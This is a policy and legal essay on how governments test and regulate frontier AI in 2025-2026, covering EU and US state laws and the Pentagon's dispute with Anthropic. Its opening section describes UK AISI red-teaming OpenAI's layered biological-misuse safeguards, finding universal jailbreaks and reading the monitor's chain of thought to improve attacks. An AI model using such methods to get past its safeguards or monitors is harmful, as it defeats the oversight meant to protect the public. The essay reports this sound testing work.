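The fullest public account of a government test covers UK AISI's work with OpenAI from May to August 2025. The testing began before the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. The institute wanted to know whether a malicious user could get help with biological weapons despite OpenAI's safeguards.

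ChatGPT Agent had several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier then picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model, the monitor, checked whether each response was safe to show. OpenAI could also ban users. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught about 84% of the responses it was meant to catch, according to OpenAI's system card.

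UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the monitor's chain of thought, the written reasoning behind its judgements, which helped them see why an attack had failed and how to improve the attack. OpenAI switched off account bans and selected protections so that the testers could examine one part of the system at a time.

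The two teams worked in rounds. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on particular results. The first rounds used an older model, o3, with earlier safeguards.

Over four rounds, government testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven. Both UK AISI and CAISI had access to prototypes, and OpenAI does not say how many of the attacks each institute found, though it praises UK AISI's investigations in particular. By the end of the summer, UK AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, a category that also includes faults in how OpenAI had set up the product.

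In response to the reports, OpenAI fixed product settings that had let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, corrected how it enforced some policies, and trained some classifiers further. It also tested its monitoring system against the jailbreaks that UK AISI had found and used them to make the system more robust.

UK AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many moderation flags. A real attacker would probably have been noticed and eventually banned.

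The result is encouraging but limited. The testers used information and conditions that no ordinary attacker would have, so some of their attacks would have been much harder to find from outside. In the rounds that the ChatGPT Agent card describes, OpenAI supplied the harmful requests the testers tried, and its own policies defined what counted as misuse, so the tests might have missed a danger that OpenAI had overlooked. Both published accounts, including the summary of UK AISI's verdict, come from OpenAI.

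### Release, publication and the missing powers

When testing ends, the developer decides whether to launch. UK AISI is not a regulator, and the published terms of CAISI's agreements do not give it the power to stop a release either.

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI afterward had a configuration problem. The institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI launched the model without that check.

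OpenAI had other evidence that the safeguards worked. The final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that other groups of outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified. This makes the decision to launch easier to defend, but it doesn't show that the final version would have stopped UK AISI's attack. A regulator with power over the release could have required a working copy and a repeat of the test.

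No published term guarantees a testing period either. The AI Security Institute lists sufficient time and better access among its needs, which suggests that it could not rely on getting enough time. The unpublished American agreements may set a minimum period, but if they do, neither the public nor a rival developer can check whether a company has respected it.

NIST's summary mentions only confidential sharing of results, not a right to publish them. The institutes do sometimes publish, as they did in November 2024 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a public report is separate from the report to the developer, and the published findings can lack detail. CAISI's cyber findings on GPT-5.5 take up a few sentences in OpenAI's system card and include no scores. CAISI found that the model did better than earlier GPT models on two sets of tests, and its experts observed a "marginal" gain over GPT-5.3-Codex.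 UK AISI's findings in the same document include percentages, margins of error and the number of attempts.

CAISI has been more open about Chinese models than American ones. It has published evaluations of DeepSeek's models, which it could obtain without the developer's cooperation. Evaluating Chinese models is also one of its assigned tasks, so this difference doesn't prove that American developers have blocked publication.

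### Whether developers should control the terms

One argument for these agreements is speed. CAISI and OpenAI began testing AI agents, a new kind of product with new kinds of flaws, without waiting for a new rule. UK AISI and OpenAI changed their tests from week to week. A statute that fixed the tests in advance might have required the wrong ones. Wu gave a similar warning about early rules.

They can also argue that cooperation makes companies more open. OpenAI showed UK AISI its monitor's private reasoning, and a company that expected a fine for every flaw might disclose less. This is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't show that access must be optional. Bank supervision already combines compulsory access with confidential discussion. A law could likewise require developers to submit models for testing while protecting them from penalties for flaws they promptly fix.

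Secrecy has a stronger justification. A published jailbreak could help criminals before the developer fixes the weakness, and details of a biological test could themselves be dangerous. Developers also have legitimate trade secrets, and an institute that leaked them would soon, and probably rightly, lose access.

The case against this design is that the tested company controls too much of the test. It can choose the model, the version and the time allowed for testing, and in some safeguard tests it supplies the harmful requests. An institute that depends on the company for access to its next model also has a reason to avoid criticising it in public. There is no direct evidence that either institute has softened a finding for this reason, though the British government's failure to criticise Anthropic over Mythos 5.1 is consistent with this concern.

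The results so far suggest that testing under these agreements works well for finding flaws and getting them fixed. UK AISI, which has about 100 staff, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star. The agreements are much weaker when a company wants to launch before the testers have finished, because the launch then follows the company's schedule.

Developers could disclose more about that schedule without revealing secrets. OpenAI's account of the cyber testing of GPT-5.5 omits the dates on which CAISI and UK AISI received the model. Publishing those dates would let outsiders judge whether the testers had days or weeks, and it would not help an attacker.

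## 2025 and 2026: optional codes and binding laws in Europe and the US states

Developers can legally decline both a testing agreement with CAISI and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A developer that doesn't sign the code must still meet the duties in the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission can fine it for failing to do so. In California, large developers write their own safety frameworks, as many had already voluntarily promised to do in Seoul, and the state can penalise a company for breaking its framework.

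### What signing the EU code changes

The AI Act sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

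The level depends mainly on training compute. The lower level starts at 10<sup>23</sup> operations and the higher at 10<sup>25</sup>, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, can also move a smaller model to the higher level if the model poses a systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025.

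The EU AI Act describes the obligations of general-purpose AI developers in broad terms, and the code of practice supplies the detail. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary and confirms that following it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

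Signing therefore gives a company a simpler way to prove that it is obeying the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and did not expect them to meet every commitment on the first day. If the Commission fines a signatory, it must take into account the company's commitments under the code. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

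A company that doesn't sign the code must demonstrate compliance by other means and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the code's. It also warns that non-signers may receive more requests for information and model access, because officials will know less about how they comply.

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must prove in another way that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed.

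### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or its scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, with access that may extend to source code. It can then require the provider to correct a breach, reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. Officials may hold talks with the company before that last step, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers legally binding.

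The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for withholding information or access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the same 3% limit for those offences. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

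The office used the first of these powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined its informal talks on compliance. Those talks were optional, but a company that skipped them could expect a formal request with a deadline and a warning about fines.

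*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow such requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

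That capacity is still small. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Enforcement may also start slowly, as it did under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers under that law but fined no platform in the first year.

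The EU amended the AI Act just before enforcement began, through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, until December 2027 or later, but it left the duties of model providers in place. It also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. For those systems, officials can enter business premises, question staff and impose daily penalties on a company that obstructs them.

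Under the amended law, when the office asks about one of these systems by "simple request", it must tell the company that it has no obligation to answer and that a false answer could bring a fine. The first requests to model providers were also titled "simple request", according to Mätzler, but different rules apply to them. A model provider can face the full 3% fine for ignoring one, according to Mondaq.

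### Whether the code is compulsory in effect

The code itself has arguably become compulsory. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, concludes from the first requests that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be meeting its three chapters in some other way. If so, a company that refuses to sign must do much the same work, explain each difference from the code and answer more questions.

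The European Commission has also begun to treat the text much like law. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It applies methods lawyers use to interpret legislation, such as considering the ordinary meaning of the words and the purpose of the rule, and ends with a detailed checklist for companies.

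The code may also demand more than the Act does. CSIS notes that the Act lets a provider evaluate its most advanced models internally. The code, however, requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts. Companies objected during the drafting that this requirement went beyond the Act.

Most of the burden comes from the Act, which the EU's legislators passed openly. The Commission cannot fine a company merely for refusing to sign the code, and xAI and Meta evidently considered refusal a real option. The 2026 amendments also removed a way for the code to become binding on everyone. The original Act (European Union, 2024) let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. The amended Act only has the Commission assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result.

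In the cost-of-refusal test, C is what the code requires beyond the Act, and the expected loss from refusing is the extra scrutiny. For a company that already uses outside evaluators, C is close to zero and signing is easy. For a company that objects to them, much depends on whether the AI Office will accept an internal evaluation from a non-signer. If it won't, the code will in practice bind companies on a point that the legislature left open. Even then, the company could challenge the decision, since the Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act (Recital 169). The reply seems stronger so far, because nobody has shown the office rejecting a method that the Act permits.

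### How SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as a set of disclosure, reporting and transparency duties. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

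Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. It must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

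The words "comply with" in SB 53 turn a company's promises into legal duties. If a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for biological risks before release, and then skips a test, it breaks the law under SB 53, whereas under the Seoul commitments it would have risked embarrassment and perhaps a complaint to the FTC. A bill analysis by the California Legislature lists a failure to follow one's own framework among the violations that carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million each. The state's Attorney General enforces these penalties, as the law firm Steptoe notes. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

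SB 53 also specifies when developers must publish, which the Seoul text left open. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. A delay like Google's with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card would now violate the law if the model was above the compute threshold.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also regularly send the office confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the full versions for five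 years. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations.

The main weakness is that the company chooses most of the promises. If the hypothetical developer no longer wants to pay for outside biological tests, it can remove them from its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law still requires the framework to describe the company's approach to outside assessment, but it doesn't require the assessment itself. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less.

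The penalty is also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. A company that would lose $100 million by delaying a model would lose less by paying the fine, even for 50 violations. But bad publicity, or a second lawsuit that uses the violation as evidence, could cost it more than the fine.

Earlier drafts of the California law were stricter. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a second analysis by the California Legislature. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a plan for annual outside audits from 2030, which the final law omits.

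### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and also makes large developers publish safety frameworks. The main difference is that developers must report safety incidents sooner, within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the state has already opened registration for developers. CSIS criticises lawmakers for removing whistleblower protections from the bill. Lawmakers also removed compulsory outside evaluation and a ban on releasing models that pose too high a risk.

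Illinois kept the audit requirement that the other two states dropped. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to make large frontier developers undergo annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. CSIS reports that auditors must identify any failure to comply and can face penalties themselves, and worries that this could discourage independent researchers from doing the work. Illinois uses the same incident deadlines as California and a similar definition of catastrophe, with a threshold of 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

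The EU's incident deadlines vary more with the type of harm. Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment. The EU rules also cover more models. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models were above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and about fifteen were between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. CSIS inferred that SB 53 would cover only OpenAI and xAI. That is probably too narrow, because the three models (GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4) are older than the current frontier, and SB 53 also counts compute a developer uses to train the same model further.

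### Four arrangements compared

| | CAISI testing agreement | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Negotiated memorandum | Optional code backed by the AI Act | California statute, in force since January 1, 2026 | New York statute, in force from January 1, 2027 |
| Published terms | Summaries only | Full text | Full text, plus each large developer's framework | Full text, plus each large developer's framework |
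| Consequence of refusal | None stated | The company must prove compliance another way and may face more requests | Refusing a duty is a violation | Refusing a duty is a violation |
| Penalty | None stated | None for not signing; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Right of appeal | None stated | Hearing before the Commission, then the Court of Justice | Defence and appeal in the state courts | Defence and appeal in the state courts |
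| Who can see the results | The developer and government testers, who sometimes publish findings | Mainly the AI Office; the public sees a summary of training content | The public sees risk summaries, with redactions; incident reports go to the state | The public sees the framework, with redactions; incident reports go to the state |

The results in the last row are of different kinds. CAISI's testers attack a model and report what they find, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require a company to report on its own work. A developer could comply fully with both state laws without giving government testers access to its model.

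### What formal rules buy and what they cost

The clearest benefit of written rules is advance notice. An EU request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the company has to supply, the deadline and the possible fines. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, no published rule specified how long the limits could last or what would happen if OpenAI refused. Under written rules, a company still has to guess how likely enforcement is, but it knows the largest penalty it could face and which conduct would trigger it.

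Formal rules also make it easier to treat companies equally. In California, every developer above the thresholds has the same duties, regardless of its chief executive's relationship with officials. The EU treats signatories and non-signatories differently, but it announced the difference in advance and lets every provider choose whether to sign. Enforcement can still be uneven, and outsiders would struggle to detect this in the EU because the Commission did not name the companies that received its first requests.

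The third benefit is that someone other than the officials who made a decision can review it. The Court of Justice can cancel a Commission fine, and a company in California can contest the Attorney General's claim in court. A court case also protects the public by creating a record of what officials demanded and why. Review is less useful to a company that has already missed a launch, so when time is short, even a formal regulator can secure compliance with an informal request.

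The most obvious drawback of binding laws is delay. The first enforcement powers over model providers came two years after the AI Act entered into force. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, eighteen months before it takes effect, and amendments have since changed it substantially. CAISI, by contrast, published its first test results less than three months after signing its first agreements.

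Rules can also become outdated. State law still uses the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations from Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in effect, although more efficient methods could produce a dangerous model with less compute. The EU deals with this problem through its power to designate smaller models. California's lawmakers considered a slower procedure for covering them but abandoned it.

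State laws also face a political risk. A December 2025 federal executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. States that refuse to change those laws could therefore lose federal funding.

Another drawback is that the rules come largely from the companies they govern. SB 53's preamble states that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and Anthropic published a template for such laws while legislators were debating them. CSIS found that the toughest state proposals failed while those that matched industry practice became law. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which the softened version of SB 53 became the standard that other states moved towards.

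It makes sense to start with existing practice, because legislators know that companies can comply and the law binds any developer that would otherwise have done less than its rivals. But existing practice is poor. CSIS cites ratings by the non-profit SaferAI, in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management. A law that makes companies follow weak frameworks will mainly keep their practices from getting worse, unless auditors or regulators can also push for better frameworks. Illinois and the EU have some means of doing that, while California and New York have so far relied mostly on publicity.

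None of the three state laws lets officials approve or block a release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because the model could find security flaws, and CSIS notes that no authority could have forced the company to do so. The AI Office can now order a model off the EU market, but only after it has gathered evidence and followed the Act's procedure. Officials who want a developer to delay a launch by a few weeks therefore still have a reason to ask informally.

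## February to April 2026: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the law on government pressure

A developer that receives an informal request has to guess what will happen if it refuses. The industry saw a public example in early 2026, when Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon and the government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor.

The dispute was about how the military could use a product it already had. Nobody had asked Anthropic to submit a model for safety testing or to postpone a release. But the officials who make such requests belong to the same government, and the lawsuits that followed tested how far American courts will protect a company that refuses a government request.

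### The contract terms

Much of the public record comes from Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement.

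That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

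The Pentagon held that the military, not a private company, decides which lawful missions its tools perform. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. The disagreement was therefore less about any planned use than about who would make the final decision. Writing for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. Michael also said that Anthropic had suggested officials call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

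That worry was reasonable, since a commander can't wait for a company's permission during an operation. But the ordinary remedy is to buy from another vendor, and Hegseth told Anthropic he had many to choose from.

### The ultimatum and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He would also stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national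 security and the second that it was essential to it.

On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies began cutting off access the same day.

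Michael signed a four-page risk memo afterwards, on March 2, and Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying that "I think we are very close here." According to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), no American company had publicly received the label before.

Anthropic estimated that if the measures lasted, they would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and eliminate between half and all of its income from defence contractors and similar clients. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. These are the company's own figures, and a court suspended the measures before the full loss became clear.

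### What other developers could learn

Tillipman writes in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that every other frontier developer had "witnessed the cost of defying the government". The episode gave them reason to raise their estimates of both p, the chance of government action, and L, the resulting loss, in the cost-of-refusal test. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

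The dispute only partly shows what could happen to a developer that declines to hand over a model for testing. Such a developer is not imposing terms on a military customer, so officials would need a different justification for punishing it. But the measures against Anthropic went well beyond the contract, reaching agencies with no role in national security and private deals with no link to the military. A developer could reasonably wonder whether officials would respond much differently to a disagreement about another subject.

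A bolder company might have concluded that it could refuse some of the government's demands and still work with it. Anthropic had kept its two prohibitions, yet in April senior White House officials held talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

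Lin issued a preliminary injunction in California on March 26. She wrote that if the chain of command was the concern, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" (Associated Press, 2026), and her order left it free to do so. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the end of April, one designation was blocked and the other was in force.

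Lin's final ruling, on August 27, largely favored Anthropic. The statute in her case, Section 3252 of the military procurement code, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that it was directed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government had also stopped defending its claim that Anthropic could alter or switch off Claude during an operation. She found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, and that the government had denied Anthropic due process and punished the company for its speech.

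Lin drew her evidence on the last point mainly from the officials themselves. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael's memo complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the disagreement became public. To win, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and she found that it had not proved this.

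The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation under the act, regardless of the company's motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the act as also requiring malicious intent.

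Steptoe lists two pieces of evidence behind the majority's view that the Pentagon's fear was reasonable: Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a potential military operation. Lin gave similar incidents much less weight. In her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned one use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei then confirmed the company had no objection.

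The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim of retaliation and found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused the contract terms. The rulings may differ partly because Lin was also judging the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott order, which are hard to explain as a buyer's caution. The government conceded that no statute authorised the boycott.

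On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

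For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. It cannot enforce the wider boycott, and other agencies can still buy from Anthropic. A developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms risks losing the Pentagon's business, including what it sells through contractors, but has some protection against losing its other business.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

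Anthropic's case was about punishment after a refusal. American courts have a separate body of law, developed mostly in disputes over speech, for officials who get others to comply by threatening punishment. Officials may criticise a company and urge it to change its behaviour, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to suppress speech that they could not lawfully ban.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It had no power to ban a book or prosecute a seller. But its notices mentioned its duty to recommend obscenity prosecutions, and it gave the lists to the police. An officer usually visited one large distributor to ask what he had done about the listed books, and the distributor stopped selling them. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional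 censorship, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) involved alleged government pressure on businesses to hurt another organization. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had privately told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its regulatory violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. Vullo also published letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the NRA. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unlawful coercion. Lin cited the case when she rejected the government's argument that a dispute over contract terms could not involve protected speech.

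The third case, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), arose from the Biden administration's private exchanges with social media platforms. Two states and five users claimed that officials had pressured the platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court voted six to three to throw out an injunction against the officials, without deciding whether they had coerced anyone. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek the injunction because they had not shown that a particular official's pressure had caused the removal of their posts or was likely to do so again.

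In *Vullo*, the Court discussed four factors that appeal courts use to tell persuasion from coercion. None is decisive alone:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- the official's authority over the recipient;
- whether the recipient perceived a threat;
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

Authority can be indirect. The commission in *Bantam Books*, for example, could only recommend prosecution. A reward can also count as a consequence, because an offer to overlook violations implies that the regulator will pursue them if the company declines.

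These factors focus on what an official said and did. The cost-of-refusal test is broader and also counts a loss that a company fears only because of what happened to a rival. A request can therefore be binding in practice even if it is not legally coercive.

### An official who asks for a delay

A CAISI scientist might email the hypothetical developer that would lose $100 million by waiting 30 days. The scientist writes that the testers have found a worrying ability and would like another month, and that the decision belongs to the company. The scientist has no power over the launch and mentions no penalty. If the developer waits because it fears the White House, it will struggle to show that this email coerced it.

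Suppose instead that a senior Commerce Department official phones and says that the department "has other tools" if the launch goes ahead. Because Commerce has authority over exports and the remark implies a consequence, a friendly tone would not help the government much.

The case is harder if the same official calls two weeks after acting against a competitor and says only that the administration would be disappointed. A court would look at the context, including whether the official mentioned the competitor and how the developer's staff described the call at the time. The official's authority and the recent action against a competitor probably should not be enough by themselves to make the call coercive, because an agency that had just enforced a rule could then hardly ask any company for anything.

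Hegseth's ultimatum was far more explicit than any of these, with a deadline and stated penalties. But part of it was ordinary bargaining, because a customer may threaten to take its business elsewhere. The threat to keep Anthropic from working with other agencies and the Pentagon's partners made the ultimatum look like coercion.

### Proving that pressure changed a decision

A developer that postpones a model usually has several possible reasons, such as a flaw found in its own tests or a lack of computing capacity for the launch. Independent reasons like these were important in *Murthy*, where the plaintiffs could not separate the government's influence from the platforms' own judgment. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before some of the official contacts.

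A developer suing over its own delay would have better evidence than those users did. The most persuasive evidence would be internal records showing a firm launch date, then a call from an official, then a new date, with no technical finding in between. But companies often have reason to describe a delay as their own choice, and those statements would count against them in a later lawsuit.

Anthropic had to prove a different link, between its speech and the government's punishment. It had unusually good evidence because the officials announced their reasons on social media, but it still persuaded only one of the two courts. An official who applies pressure in a private phone call leaves a judge far less evidence to examine.

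### Whether a court would hear the case

Even clear proof of pressure might not be enough, because the coercion cases protect speech and a product launch may not count as speech. Lin protected Anthropic's public criticism of the government. Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* notes that she did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects the limits a company sets on its customers.

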